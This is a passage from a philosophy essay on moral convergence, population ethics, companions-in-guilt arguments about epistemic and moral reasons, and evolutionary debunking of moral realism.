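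Parfit also tried to reduce the disagreement between moral theories. He argued that the best versions of Kantian ethics, contractualism and rule consequentialism (which judges acts by the rules that would have the best results if people followed them) support the same principles. He compared their defenders to climbers on different sides of the same mountain. *Parfit, Convergence, and Underdetermination* objects that theories can agree in their verdicts and still disagree about what explains them, as Ivo and Lena did when both wanted Marta to keep her promise. The theories Parfit hoped for would agree about every act, so anyone who only wanted to know what to do could use whichever was easiest to apply. But Parfit made the theories match by revising each one, and many consequentialists would reject the revision because they judge each act by its own results, not by rules.

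### Caligula and future Tuesdays

Singer and Scanlon at least share an interest in treating people well, but Sharon Street asks us to consider beings who are perfectly coherent and share almost none of our values. One is the coherent Caligula. Another, invented by Parfit, is a man who cares about his pleasures and pains on every day except future Tuesdays, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain next Wednesday. Parfit thought this plainly irrational. Street defends both characters on the ground that a person's reasons depend on what that person values.

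Such a case loses some of its force whether or not the man's preferences change when Tuesday comes. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) discusses a version in which they change at midnight, so that on Tuesday he bitterly regrets having booked the operation for that day. We can then criticise him for the conflict between his earlier and later preferences without appealing to any particular value. If he remains indifferent on Tuesday, there is no such conflict, but one may doubt that a pain he doesn't mind at all is agony.

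Caligula is harder to explain away, because wanting other people to suffer involves no confusion. Street accepts that he has a reason to torture people, but makes this less shocking by adding that his reason is not ours, that we may condemn him and that we would be right to stop him. But his coherence alone does not show that he has such a reason. *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), a seminar handout on Street's work, examines her step from what a person judges to what that person has reason to do. Street observes that a woman who thinks she must get to Rome at once, and knows that only a plane will get her there, cannot with full awareness judge that she has no reason to board one. Street concludes that the woman does have a reason to board. But if I judge that you must get to Rome at once, I am equally committed to judging that you have a reason to board, and my judgment gives you no such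 reason. Street's inference therefore also needs the assumption that a person's own judgments create reasons for that person. A realist can reject this assumption and still say that Caligula is wrong, while agreeing that no argument would ever move him.

The Caligula example therefore counts against convergence among all possible reasoners, but it doesn't settle the question of moral truth. It also has little bearing on Ivo and Lena, who both think that the promise and the stranger matter. We might reasonably expect careful people to move closer to agreement without expecting every possible mind to do so.

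Smith wants more than this, and in 2024 he offered a new argument that even Caligula makes a mistake. He starts from the idea that some kinds of thing come with a standard for being a good member of the kind. A good parasite, for example, succeeds in living off its host. An agent forms beliefs about how to get what it wants and acts on them, so agents too can be better or worse as agents. The best agents do what they have reason to do robustly, meaning that they would still do it if their circumstances or desires changed somewhat. An agent does this only precariously if what he now wants for tomorrow may conflict with what he will want tomorrow, or if he lives among people willing to obstruct him. It would be less precarious if every agent wanted all agents to be able to learn and to satisfy their desires, and wanted not to interfere with them. Smith concludes that any ideal agent has these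 two desires, and that someone who lacks them is open to reasoned criticism.

Caligula obviously lacks the two desires. If everyone else had them, he would be just as secure without them, so Smith has to explain why lacking them is a mistake on Caligula's part and not merely bad for other people. Smith answers that ideal agents live among other ideal agents, so one standard has to apply to all of them. Caligula could grant that he falls short of that standard and ask why he should care about being an ideal agent. Telling him that he is a poor example of one seems unlikely to change his mind.

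Even if the argument works, it supports a much narrower agreement than the one in *The Moral Problem*. Ideal agents would share a desire to help and a desire not to interfere, but Smith requires only that both desires be suitably strong. Two agents who met this requirement could still weigh the desires differently when they conflict, as in Marta's case, where a stranger needs help and her friend is relying on her.

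### What would explain the agreement

In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Williams argued that ethics differs from science in what would explain convergence, not in whether convergence could happen. He allowed that human beings might well come to share one ethical outlook. When scientists converge on an answer, the best explanation can be that the answer represents how things are. Investigators with different instruments, and perhaps different senses, agree on water's chemical composition because water has that composition, and their theory helps to explain how they could discover it. Williams saw no prospect of explaining general ethical agreement this way. People might come to share an ethical outlook because they faced similar problems, traded with one another or had learned from the same teachers, and none of these explanations involves a moral fact.

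He allowed that there is ethical knowledge of a kind. Words such as "cowardly" and "treacherous" both describe and evaluate, and people who use them can apply them correctly and agree. They know that an act was treacherous much as they know that a coat is warm. But another society may have no use for the word, and people who do use it may stop after reflection. The agreement then disappears, though no one has discovered that the old judgments misapplied the word.

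A defender of Smith can answer that arguments might explain moral agreement. If everyone gave up a principle because someone had shown that it was arbitrary, we could explain their agreement without supposing that a moral fact acted on their minds, just as we don't suppose that numbers act on the minds of mathematicians. This seems a good answer to the demand for a causal explanation, but the defender must still show that the arguments convinced people because they were good. We should therefore ask Williams's question about any actual agreement, including one between machines about Marta, and find out what would have made the parties disagree.

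### Four principles that cannot all be true

Population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people, is a good place to compare ethics with logic because its practitioners prove theorems. Parfit started the subject with the mere addition paradox in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Michael Huemer has used a closely related but shorter version, which has four principles.

1. If a change makes everyone who already exists better off, and also adds people whose lives are worth living, the result is better.
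2. Of two populations with the same number of people, one with higher total welfare, equally shared, is better.
3. If Z is better than Y, and Y is better than X, then Z is better than X.
4. A population of people with lives barely worth living, however large, is never better than a smaller population of people with superb lives.

Suppose population X has 1,000 people with a welfare of 100 each, which is superb. Population Y has the same people at 101, plus a million others at 1, whose lives are barely worth living. By the first principle, Y is better than X. The total welfare in Y is 101,000 + 1,000,000 = 1,101,000. Population Z has as many people as Y, 1,001,000, all with a welfare of 2. Its total is 2,002,000, shared equally, so by the second principle Z is better than Y. By the third, Z is better than X. But everyone in Z has a life that is barely worth living, so by the fourth principle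 Z is not better than X.

Nobody who understands this argument can accept all four principles. Each has defenders and critics. Huemer rejects the fourth and accepts what Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion. Larry Temkin doubts the third. Someone who ranks populations by average welfare rejects the first, because the average falls from 100 in X to about 1.1 in Y. But ranking by average welfare also has the ugly consequence that adding one tortured person to X is better than adding 1,000 people with good lives. Adding the tortured person, with a welfare of −100, lowers the average to 99.8, while adding the 1,000 people, each with a welfare of 50, lowers it to 75.

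Gustaf Arrhenius has proved a series of impossibility theorems from weaker conditions, which makes it much harder to avoid the problem by finding better principles. According to one of them, no ranking of populations satisfies all five of its conditions. The mildest condition is that, of two populations of the same size, the first is better if its members all have the same welfare and are all better off than anyone in the second.

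Logic does limit how confident a reasoner can be in these principles. If four principles cannot all be true, the probabilities that each is false must add up to at least 1, so a coherent reasoner's average confidence in them cannot exceed 75%. But the limit applies only to the total, so Ivo could be 90% confident in the first three principles and 30% confident in the fourth, while Lena is 90% confident in the last three and 30% confident in the first. Both are coherent and understand the theorem, yet they disagree about whether Z is better than X.

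Mathematicians who disagree about the continuum hypothesis are in a similar position, but they can leave their question open, while a government deciding how many people there should be can't.

The paradox also shows how the order in which people meet arguments might affect their conclusions. Suppose Lena learns the first two principles first, finds them obvious and builds other views on them. When she reaches the Repugnant Conclusion, she may accept it as a surprising discovery. Ivo hears about the Repugnant Conclusion first, thinks it absurd and concludes that one of the argument's premises is false. Each can defend a coherent set of beliefs. The same problem arises for proposals to have an AI system work out what people would value after ideal reflection, since somebody has to decide where the reflection starts.

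If Lena were an ideal reasoner with unlimited time, she could work through the arguments in every order and see whether her conclusion changed. If it never did, the order would not matter. Otherwise, she would at least know that her confidence depended partly on the order in which she happened to meet them. She might then suspend judgment, which is more honest than favoring that order, but it would not tell her which population is better.

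### What philosophers think, and how stable their judgments are

No one has access to ideal reasoners, and the nearest available group is professional philosophers, who have thought about these questions for years and know the main arguments. David Bourget and David Chalmers have surveyed them twice through PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work. In 2009 they invited 1,972 members of 99 leading departments, and 931 replied. About 26% accepted or leaned towards deontology, the view that some acts are wrong even when they have the best results. Another 24% chose consequentialism, 18% chose virtue ethics, which starts from good character, and the remaining 32% gave other answers. In 2020 Bourget and Chalmers invited a wider group of 7,685 philosophers and received 1,785 replies. This time respondents could choose more than one view, and the figures were about 32% for deontology, 31%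 for consequentialism and 37% for virtue ethics. No theory came close to a majority in either survey, though small shifts between them are hard to interpret because the sample and format changed.

More philosophers agree that there are moral truths than agree on which theory describes them. In 2009, 56% accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 28% towards anti-realism. In 2020, the figures were 62% and 26%.

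In the surveys, philosophers agree less about logic than one might expect. Only about 52% of the 2009 respondents favoured classical logic, fewer than favoured moral realism, and the share in 2020 was again only a little over half. About 15% chose a non-classical logic in 2009, and the rest gave other answers, such as not knowing the issue well enough. So philosophers disagree about the correct theory in both subjects. But they disagree less about particular verdicts in logic than in ethics, and supporters of rival logics seldom differ on them.

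In ethics, respondents agree more on some cases than on others. In 2020 about 63% would turn a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one, and 13% would not. Only 22% would push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, and 56% would not. Both majorities are large for a group that splits three ways on theory. On eating animals, 48% thought it permissible to eat meat in ordinary circumstances, while about 45% favoured vegetarianism or veganism. That disagreement is about something most people do every day, and it does not obviously depend on a fact one side has missed.

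In a 2012 experiment, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested whether philosophers' moral judgments depend on the order in which they read the cases. They asked 324 professional philosophers, 753 other academics and 1,389 people outside academia to judge pairs of scenarios, such as diverting a trolley and pushing a man in front of it, in different orders. People who read the pushing case first tended to judge the two acts more alike, and the effect was about as large among philosophers as in the other groups. They then asked participants whether they accepted general principles, including that using a person's death as a means is worse than causing it as a side effect. The order of the earlier scenarios substantially affected which principles the philosophers endorsed, apparently because some of them chose principles to fit the judgments they had just made.

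In 2015 Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested some obvious excuses for these effects. They made some participants wait and encouraged them to consider other versions of the case and other ways of describing it. They also looked separately at philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion or were experts on the issue. The effects were no smaller in any of these cases. Wording similarly influenced answers to a problem where a health programme is described as either saving 200 of 600 people or letting 400 of them die, which is the same outcome.

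These experiments are evidence against the view that expertise makes judgements stable, but they measured quick answers to a few well-known puzzles, and a delay within an online questionnaire is not much like years of reflection. The comparison with logic is more informative. People who fail the Wason selection task later recognise the correct answer and see why theirs was wrong. A philosopher who learns that the order of the cases influenced her knows that a different order could have led her to a different answer, but she still doesn't know which answer is correct.

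Philosophers' beliefs can also change without much effect on what they do, which matters for Smith's claim about desires. Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust (2014) surveyed ethicists, other philosophers and professors in other fields in the United States. About 60% of the ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 45% of the other philosophers and 19% of the other professors. Yet 37% of the ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33% of the other philosophers and 45% of the other professors. Smith could reply that these ethicists are not fully rational, which is true by his definition, but he would then need other evidence of what they would desire if they were.

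### Is ethics too young to judge?

At the end of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit argued that belief in God had held back moral reasoning and that open disbelief by a majority was very recent, so nobody could yet predict whether we would all agree about ethics as we do about mathematics. Gibbard, reviewing *On What Matters* in the London Review of Books in 2012, recalled that Parfit had called non-religious ethics the youngest and least advanced of the sciences, and added that a mature ethics might take generations to formulate.

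This is a reason not to treat the present surveys as final, but only a weak reason to expect agreement, because a young subject can also become permanently divided. Secular ethics is also somewhat older than Parfit suggests. Aristotle and Confucius did not rest their arguments about how to live mainly on divine commands. Modern formal logic dates only from Gottlob Frege's work of 1879, and within about fifty years logicians agreed on what follows from what in the standard system. They agreed quickly because they could check each other's derivations, and more time alone will not give ethics a similar way to check arguments.

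Smith and Huemer cite historical evidence, which is stronger support than a call for patience. Smith points out that people once disagreed just as stubbornly about matters that moral argument has since settled. Huemer, in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skeptics* (2016), argues that societies in most of the world have become more liberal over the centuries, turning against slavery, judicial torture and wars of conquest, and towards democracy and equal rights for women. He thinks such a steady trend across different cultures is hard to explain unless people are gradually discovering moral truths.

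Sobel had already argued that Smith needs cases in which people from radically different cultures came to agree because the arguments were good. Much of the moral argument that produced agreement in the past contained errors of fact and logic. It often reached people who were badly placed to object, who already shared the speaker's moral vocabulary and education, or who found the speaker persuasive for other reasons. Sobel also points out that Smith can't easily rely on Parfit's optimism. If religion prevented moral reasoning from developing freely, then the many past agreements that relied on religious authority are poor evidence of where free reasoning leads. This makes the campaign against the British slave trade an awkward example, since Quakers and evangelical Christians did much to lead it.

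Huemer's trend similarly has other possible explanations. Liberal countries have been rich, well armed and eager to trade, so their values could have spread whether or not they were correct. Growing wealth may also make people everywhere less tolerant of violence. These explanations are compatible with Huemer's, because people can adopt a true belief for several reasons at once. But they all predict much the same history. To tell them apart, we would need societies that became liberal with little outside contact or pressure.

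Population ethics gives a small example of expert agreement that doesn't depend on armies or trade. For decades, many researchers rejected any theory that implied the Repugnant Conclusion. In 2021, Stéphane Zuber and 28 other philosophers and economists agreed in a joint statement, *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, that implying the conclusion is not enough to disqualify a theory. They still disagreed about which theory to adopt, and some found the conclusion hard to accept, but impossibility theorems had helped persuade them by showing that every theory has some unattractive implication.

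## Companions in guilt: moral reasons and reasons for belief

In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), Mackie argued that moral facts would be too strange to exist. On this view, called error theory, people who agree that someone must keep a promise are all mistaken. A popular reply is that reasons for belief are equally strange, and that nobody can do without them.

### Mackie's argument from queerness

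If it is wrong for Marta to break her promise, she has a reason to keep it even if she doesn't want to. Philosophers call a reason categorical if it applies to people whatever they want. Many everyday reasons are not categorical. Someone who wants to catch an early train has a reason to set an alarm, but she loses that reason if she decides to stay home. The rules of fashion apply even to people who don't care about them, but those people can wear white after Labor Day without making a real mistake. Moral reasons seem to have more authority. If Marta ignores her promise because she doesn't care about promises, most people would say she is still making a mistake.

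Mackie doubted that anything in the world could have this authority. Anyone can see the sofa, the van and the friend waiting on the pavement. That Marta must not stop would be a further fact, and it is much harder to say what that fact would consist in, how it would arise from the ordinary ones, how anyone could detect it, or why noticing it should move her to act. Mackie called such facts "queer", meaning odd. He concluded that no reasons have this authority, and that moral judgments are mistaken because they presuppose such reasons.

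He also wrote that, in reply, defenders of objective values should "look for companions in guilt", meaning other things we accept that share the suspicious feature. Cowie and Rowland's *Introduction* to a 2020 collection of papers on this strategy gives a simple example. Someone might argue that there are no moral facts because people disagree so much about them. But people also disagree about whether the earth is 4.5 billion years old or 6,000, and nobody concludes that it has no age.

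A companions-in-guilt argument needs a companion that shares the feature that makes moral facts seem suspect. John McDowell compared values to colours, which depend on how our senses respond to the world. A rose doesn't become blue because someone thinks it is, so the comparison helps to show that facts can depend on us and still leave room for error. But it doesn't address Mackie's main complaint, which was about requirements, because a rose's colour doesn't require anyone to do anything.

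### Cuneo's argument

Suppose the friend sends Marta a photograph of the van parked outside. The photograph gives her a reason to believe the van has come, even if she would rather not know because she is enjoying her conversation with the stranger. Epistemic facts are facts about what someone ought to believe or has reason to believe. Terence Cuneo built an argument on them in *The Normative Web* (2007). Fletcher's *Uneasy Companions* (2009) sets it out roughly as follows.

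1. If there are no moral facts, there are no epistemic facts.
2. There are epistemic facts.
3. So there are moral facts.
4. If there are moral facts, moral realism is true.
5. So moral realism is true.

Philosophers call the first line the parity premise and the second the existence premise. Cuneo supports the parity premise by arguing that the usual objections to moral facts can also be raised against epistemic facts. For instance, no instrument detects the fact that Marta ought to believe the van has come, and it is not obvious how that fact arises from the photograph.

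The fourth line depends on a broad use of "moral realism". Cuneo allows moral facts to depend on minds, so some constructivists count as realists in his sense. Even if the argument works, it leaves open whether moral facts are independent of what anyone thinks or wants.

A more modest version concludes only that Mackie's argument fails. In *Moral Error Theory and the Argument from Epistemic Reasons* (2013), Cosker-Rowland (who has also published as Rowland) points out that error theorists of Mackie's kind deny that there are any categorical reasons. If Marta has a categorical reason to believe that the van has come, they are wrong. They can't reply that her reason is for a belief while a moral reason is for an action, because they object to the very idea of one thing being a categorical reason for another.

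Error theorists might instead say that reasons for belief aren't categorical, and that we have them only because true beliefs help us get what we want. Cosker-Rowland answers with a case borrowed from Cuneo. Ella wants only peace of mind, and she is so fragile that thinking about her family would destroy it. She has excellent evidence that her father has cancer. She may have good practical reasons to avoid the subject, but she still seems to have some reason to believe he is ill. An error theorist can agree that her evidence is excellent, however, without agreeing that she has any reason to believe what it supports.

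### Are reasons for belief just evidence?

The philosopher Chris Heathwood thinks the parity premise is false because an epistemic fact may be just a fact about probability. His case adapts G. E. Moore's open question argument. "This would make someone happier, but there is no moral reason to do it" may be false, but it doesn't contradict itself, so "moral reason" can't mean "something that would make someone happier". Moore thought every definition of a moral word in non-moral terms fails this test. But Heathwood thinks there is something incoherent in saying that the photograph makes it more likely that the van has come and is no reason to believe it. If a reason for belief is just a fact that makes something more probable, error theorists have nothing to object to. Heathwood is a moral realist, and he writes that he doesn't welcome this objection to Cuneo's argument.

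Cosker-Rowland replies with counterexamples. Going to the office today makes it more likely that you will die there today, but if you are healthy, it seems to be no reason to believe that you will. The stricter view that a reason must make the belief highly probable also faces a counterexample. If a man has been taking his wife's contraceptive pills, it is highly probable, given that fact, that he is not pregnant, but his taking them is no reason to believe it.

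Each case is a counterexample to a simple definition, but neither is a counterexample to a definition that combines the two. Going to the office raises the probability of dying there but leaves it tiny, while the pills make no difference to a probability that was already high. So a defender of Heathwood could say that a reason must raise the probability and also leave it high. This definition needs a threshold for "high". Cowie's *Companions in Guilt Arguments in Metaethics* (2018), a survey of the debate, notes that the obvious threshold is "high enough that one may believe it", which brings back the idea of what people may and may not believe. Heathwood's defender can avoid this by dropping the threshold. The defender must then accept that going to the office is an extremely weak reason to expect to die there, but that seems a minor drawback.

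Some philosophers would still object that probability is a matter of how confident it is reasonable to be. Heathwood replies that wet streets make it reasonable to be more confident that it rained last night because they make rain more probable, not the other way round. Philosophers continue to argue about the test. *Epistemological closed questions* supports Heathwood, while *Defending the Moral\Epistemic Parity* defends Cuneo. The test depends on whether a sentence sounds contradictory, and competent speakers disagree about whether it does.

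Cosker-Rowland has a second argument, adapted from Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons. Imagine a planet where people say that there is always a moral reason to keep a promise, while we say there is one only if keeping it makes someone happy. If "moral reason" just named whatever feature guides each group's use of the words, the two groups would be talking about different things. But they seem to disagree. They would also seem to disagree if we counted every rise in probability as a reason for belief and they didn't. This suggests that "reason" means more than probability in the epistemic case too, although the argument would not convince someone who expected the two groups to be misunderstanding each other.

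Other critics of the parity premise compare reasons for belief to the standards of an activity. David Papineau says that the rules of chess may require you to move your queen, but this requirement has no force for someone with no interest in playing. He thinks the standards of inquiry similarly specify how to find the truth but don't require us to look for it. Jonas Olson, an error theorist, has suggested that reasons for belief depend on what beliefs are for. A belief that goes against the evidence would then be defective in roughly the way a blunt knife is, and that kind of defect is not too strange to exist.

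Campbell (2017), in *Companions in Guilt Arguments and Moore's Paradox*, rejects the comparison with games. Two players who can't agree on when the ball is out can each play by their own rules, and then they no longer disagree. But if two people disagree about whether an unfamiliar animal is a tiger, they can't settle the matter by each adopting their own rules for belief. This is a good reply to Papineau, but it is less effective against Heathwood and Olson, because neither of them thinks that we choose what counts as evidence.

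### Cowie's master argument

Christopher Cowie (2014) argues in *Why Companions in Guilt Arguments Won't Work* that arguments of this kind can't succeed. He reasons that if an argument for the existence of epistemic facts has a parallel that shows there are moral facts, we can use that parallel directly and don't need the comparison with epistemic facts. If it has no such parallel, epistemic facts have support that moral facts lack. He compares this to the philosophy of mathematics, where some philosophers who distrust abstract objects accept numbers because they are indispensable to science, but don't accept every other abstract object.

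This dilemma is weaker than it looks, because two arguments of the same form can differ in force. If someone is more certain that she knows something than that torture is wrong, she could learn from an argument that starts with knowledge. Louise Hanson, whose reply Cowie and Rowland summarise, adds that we can read these arguments either as claims about what exists or as ways of persuading an opponent, and that Cowie's dilemma fails once we separate the two. The force of the comparison with numbers depends on what the error theorist claims. If he claims that categorical reasons are impossible, a single example refutes him, wherever it comes from. If he claims only that they are suspicious enough to need special support, a reason to believe that the van has come doesn't help show that Marta has a reason to keep her promise.

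Cowie's *Good News for Moral Error Theorists* (2015) gives a stronger version, which he calls the master argument. The argument uses the idea of evidential support. One fact gives evidential support to another by making it more probable.

1. Error theorists have to accept that there are reasons for belief only if such reasons are the same thing as evidential support.
2. If they are something more, error theorists can accept the evidence and deny the reasons, so nobody has established the existence premise.
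3. If they are the same thing, reasons for belief reduce to facts about probability. Moral reasons have no such reduction, so the parity premise is false.
4. Reasons for belief either are the same thing as evidential support or are something more.
5. So the companions-in-guilt argument fails either way.

An error theorist can agree, for example, that the photograph makes it likely that the van has come, but deny that Marta has any reason to believe it has. This is an odd thing to deny, but Cowie points out that error theorists already deny that it is wrong to torture the innocent.

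Cowie also offers a reason to think that someone can have evidence for a claim without having a reason to believe it. Suppose Marta can see from the thickness of the stranger's folder that it holds more than fifty sheets, and nothing she will ever care about depends on this. The thickness is evidence about the number of sheets, but Cowie doubts that it gives her a reason to believe anything. Campbell replies that a child with no interest in arithmetic would then have no reason to believe that 2 + 2 = 4. He thinks Marta is free not to investigate the folder, but once she has the evidence, she has a reason to believe what it supports. He compares this to promising, since nobody has to make a promise, but anyone who does is bound by it.

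Campbell's main argument against the second step begins with a puzzle of Moore's. "It is raining, but I don't believe it" is absurd to say, even though it could be true. "I have evidence that the van has come, but no reason to believe it" sounds at least as absurd. Campbell explains this by saying that what we believe depends partly on what we would accept as evidence for it. Suppose explorers on another planet find plant-eating cats that are genetically similar to tigers. Whether these cats refute Marta's belief that all tigers eat meat depends on whether she would count them as tigers. Campbell concludes that someone who treated nothing as a reason for belief would not have beliefs at all.

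The absurdity alone may show only that people who notice evidence can hardly help responding to it. To rule this out, Campbell has to reject the common view that a belief can represent the world in a definite way independently of the believer's attitudes, as he openly acknowledges. But companions-in-guilt arguments were attractive because they seemed to avoid disputes that large.

Cosker-Rowland and others also challenge Cowie's third step. They ask why moral reasons should not reduce to something unmysterious if reasons for belief do. Cowie answers that we can come to believe that it is raining without wanting anything, but on the usual view we can't act intentionally without some desire. If a reason must be able to motivate, then a reason for action that is independent of every desire looks impossible, while a reason for belief that is independent of every desire does not. He also suggests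 that a belief succeeds by being true and a desire by being satisfied, and that nothing in the nature of desire gives Caligula a reason to want something else. These differences are plausible, though a moral realist will reject the claim that reasons depend on motivation.

Campbell objects to reducing epistemic facts to descriptive ones. He quotes Heathwood's own remark that if epistemic facts are purely descriptive, to call a belief unreasonable is only to say that it is unlikely to be true, not that we really must give it up. The reduced reasons would then lack the authority that made them categorical. If that is right, then on both halves of Cowie's dilemma the dispute depends on whether we can do without reasons for belief that have real authority.

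### Can anyone do without reasons for belief?

Cuneo thinks that denying all epistemic facts has three intolerable results. Nobody would have any reason to accept the denial. No belief would be more justified than any other, so belief in astronomy would be no more justified than belief in astrology. And no argument could support its conclusion, including any argument for the denial.

Olson and Bart Streumer have both defended the denial. They accept that if it is true, we have no reason to believe it, but they don't think this makes it false. For example, "There are no believers" was true before there were any animals, although nobody could ever have believed it truly. Olson also distinguishes evidence from reasons, so he can offer evidence for his view without claiming that anyone has a categorical reason to accept it. Readers who want true beliefs will still have a desire-based reason to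 follow the evidence. Fletcher similarly points out that Cuneo treats evidence and reasons for belief as the same thing, although his opponents say they are different.

Streumer goes further and argues that nobody can fully believe the theory. He says that we can't believe something while thinking there is no reason at all to believe it, and that this theory implies there is never a reason to believe anything. He thinks this limits what people can believe but has no bearing on whether the theory is true.

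So denying that there are reasons for belief is not self-defeating, but it may still have unacceptable implications. Cosker-Rowland argues that knowledge requires justification and justification requires a reason for belief, so if there are no such reasons, nobody knows anything. Yet someone who is thinking knows that there is thought, and everyone knows that they don't know everything. We are more certain of these things than of any premise in the case for error theory. These beliefs are also harder to explain away as products of evolution than the belief that torture is wrong, because nobody could mistakenly believe that there is thought.

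An error theorist can save knowledge by saying that it requires only good evidence. Cosker-Rowland finds this inconsistent, since error theorists don't allow moral realists to save morality by redefining "wrong" as "harmful". The criticism is partly fair, but the two cases differ somewhat. Most people would think "wrong" had lost something important if it meant only "harmful". If Marta's belief that the van has come is true and rests on excellent evidence, but she has no further obligation to hold it, it is less clear what her knowledge lacks.

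Cowie's survey describes a more serious difficulty. Some philosophers think that part of what makes a state of mind a belief, rather than a guess or a daydream, is that it ought to be true. If they are right, denying all epistemic facts means denying that anyone believes anything. Olson can reply that this "ought" reduces to something his view allows, but he has to show how.

Someone convinced by Mackie may accept the parity premise and give up reasons for belief as well. For anyone else, the existence premise is more plausible than the claim that there are no categorical reasons. The parity premise is the weaker of the two, and Cosker-Rowland has since offered another argument against it. *Moral Error Theory without Epistemic Error Theory* argues that there are no irreducible second-personal reasons, which are reasons that come from one person's authority to make demands on another. Marta's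 friend can demand that she turn up and resent it if she doesn't, but nobody has that kind of claim on her belief about the van. If morality depends on such reasons and there are none, there could be reasons for belief but no moral facts.

Richard Joyce similarly argues that some parts of the case for error theory, such as the link between morality and free will, have no counterpart for belief. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews doubts that this helps error theorists much, because nearly all of them rely on some form of Mackie's argument and would have a much weaker case without it.

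### From moral facts to agreement about them

Even if Cuneo's argument succeeds, Ivo and Lena could both accept all of it and still disagree about Marta, because it doesn't establish which moral facts there are. Moral facts might also exist without anyone being able to discover them. For example, Julius Caesar either sneezed on his tenth birthday or he didn't, but we have no reason to expect more capable historians to agree about it.

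The existence of moral facts implies convergence only if reasoners can discover these facts and get better at it as their ability grows. The parity premise doesn't establish this, since it is only about whether the facts exist. Philosophers who want to defend moral knowledge often compare morality with mathematics instead. Reasoners also have a special motive to agree about some epistemic norms, because they can't reason without them. This weakens any second claim of parity, between how far reasoners agree about what to believe and how far they would agree about what to do.

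Carroll's tortoise, who granted the premises but would not draw the conclusion, offered no rival way of reasoning. Hallvard Lillehammer, in *Companions in Guilt* (2007), calls a concept strongly inescapable if competent speakers can't reasonably refuse to use it. The concept of a contradiction is strongly inescapable, but the concept of being "unladylike" isn't. He thinks anyone with goals must accept some norms about how to achieve them, but that no such norm determines the goals. Fletcher adds that it is hard to imagine a coherent set of epistemic norms fundamentally unlike ours, while the ethical norms of different cultures do seem to differ that much.

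To cause as much suffering as possible, Caligula needs evidence as much as any doctor does, because he has to find out where his victims are and what hurts them. He has no similar need for a norm against cruelty.

Still, reasoners who all accept some epistemic norms may not accept the same ones. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to show this. A thing is grue if it is either green and first examined before 2040, or blue and not examined before 2040. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. Someone who expects all emeralds to be grue will expect those first examined from 2040 on to be blue. He is an epistemic counterpart of Caligula, in that he seems unreasonable but avoids contradictions, respects evidence and expects the future to be like the past, as he describes it.

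The man's prediction will fail when somebody digs up a green emerald after 2040. He could choose a later date and try again, but each time he would have another failure to explain. Caligula, by contrast, could torture people all his life without observing anything that conflicts with his values. This gives us more reason to expect convergence about emeralds than about cruelty, even among reasoners who start far apart.

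Cuneo has tried to show that inquiry requires some moral norms as well. People often can't tell at once what their evidence supports, so he thinks they need ideas such as carelessness, dishonesty and undue partiality, which are partly moral. Cowie replies that these may be only useful rules of thumb, and that calling an inquirer careless does not imply that he has done anything morally wrong. Even if Cuneo is right, the morality that inquiry requires is very limited. Poisoners working as a team have to keep honest records and judge each other's results fairly, but they can do so without any concern for the people they plan to poison.

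Korsgaard and Smith look for norms that people must accept in order to act, which would be a closer parallel to the norms of reasoning. But even if Smith is right that ideal agents share some desires, those desires don't settle Marta's case.

If a norm is inescapable, meaning that every reasoner has to accept it in order to reason, that is enough to explain why they all accept it, whether or not any fact makes the norm correct. Reasoners could agree on such norms without having discovered any epistemic facts. Their agreement therefore gives us no reason to expect them to discover moral facts, even if the two kinds of fact are equally real.

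Justin Clarke-Doane doubts that moral facts would settle much even if they exist. His *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) accepts that realism about normative facts is easy to establish, but argues that we would still have to decide how to act. Suppose it is a fact that stopping is wrong by Ivo's standard, and also a fact that it is permissible by Lena's. Marta could know both facts and still have to decide whether to stop. Ramon Das has replied to Clarke-Doane's earlier work that facts about rival standards for belief would likewise leave us to decide what to believe. That would restore the parity between moral reasons and reasons for belief, but only by showing that both have the same problem.

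Some philosophers make moral facts depend on convergence. Frank Jackson hopes to define moral terms by the commonplaces that people would accept once ordinary morality had matured. Cowie points out that moral terms would have no such definition if well-informed people's mature moral views did not converge, but that reasons for belief might still have one, which would make the parity premise false. Smith's 1994 theory also made moral facts depend on agreement among rational people. Anyone who accepts such a theory needs grounds for expecting convergence before accepting the parity premise, so they can't get those grounds from Cuneo's argument.

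## The evolutionary debunking argument and the replies to it

Moral facts could exist without anyone being able to discover them, and some philosophers think biology gives us reason to fear that this is our situation. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin wrote that if people lived under exactly the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters. Darwin didn't conclude that our sense of duty is unreliable, but others have. A debunking argument tries to show that a belief's origin gives us reason to stop trusting it. In an evolutionary debunking argument, that origin is natural selection, which favours whatever helps creatures leave descendants.

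### Street's dilemma

Street, who defended the coherent Caligula, gives the best-known version of the evolutionary debunking argument in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). She directs it at realism about value in general, which includes moral realism.

1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value.
2. If realism is true, this influence either has some relation to the truth about value or has none.
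3. If it has none, most of our value judgments are probably mistaken.
4. If it has some, selection must have favoured ancestors who could grasp the truth about value.
5. That is a poor scientific explanation of why people value what they do.
6. So realists must accept either widespread error or a poor scientific explanation.

Street supports the first premise with judgments that people make in nearly every culture, such as that we owe more to our own children than to strangers and that we have reason to help those who have helped us. People who thought the opposite would have left few descendants. Street thinks we inherit simpler tendencies to feel that a situation calls for a certain response, rather than beliefs about, say, promises. Chimpanzees seem to have such tendencies too, and our considered judgments grow out of them. If we had evolved more like lions, men might feel that they ought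 to kill other men's infants, and the mothers might not blame them.

Street admits that her evolutionary claims are partly speculative. *Evolutionary hypotheses and moral skepticism* (Isserow) notes that debunkers have traditionally relied on a story about how our moral faculties could have arisen. But the argument needs only the outline of such a story. Koon (2021), in *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking*, reports that most researchers think cooperation was central to the evolution of morality. He knows of no researcher who thinks selection favoured a moral sense because it produced true beliefs about independent moral facts.

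A realist might say that natural selection had no relation to the truth about value. Street replies that we would then be like someone who sets out for Bermuda but lets the wind and tides steer the boat, and who could get there only by luck.

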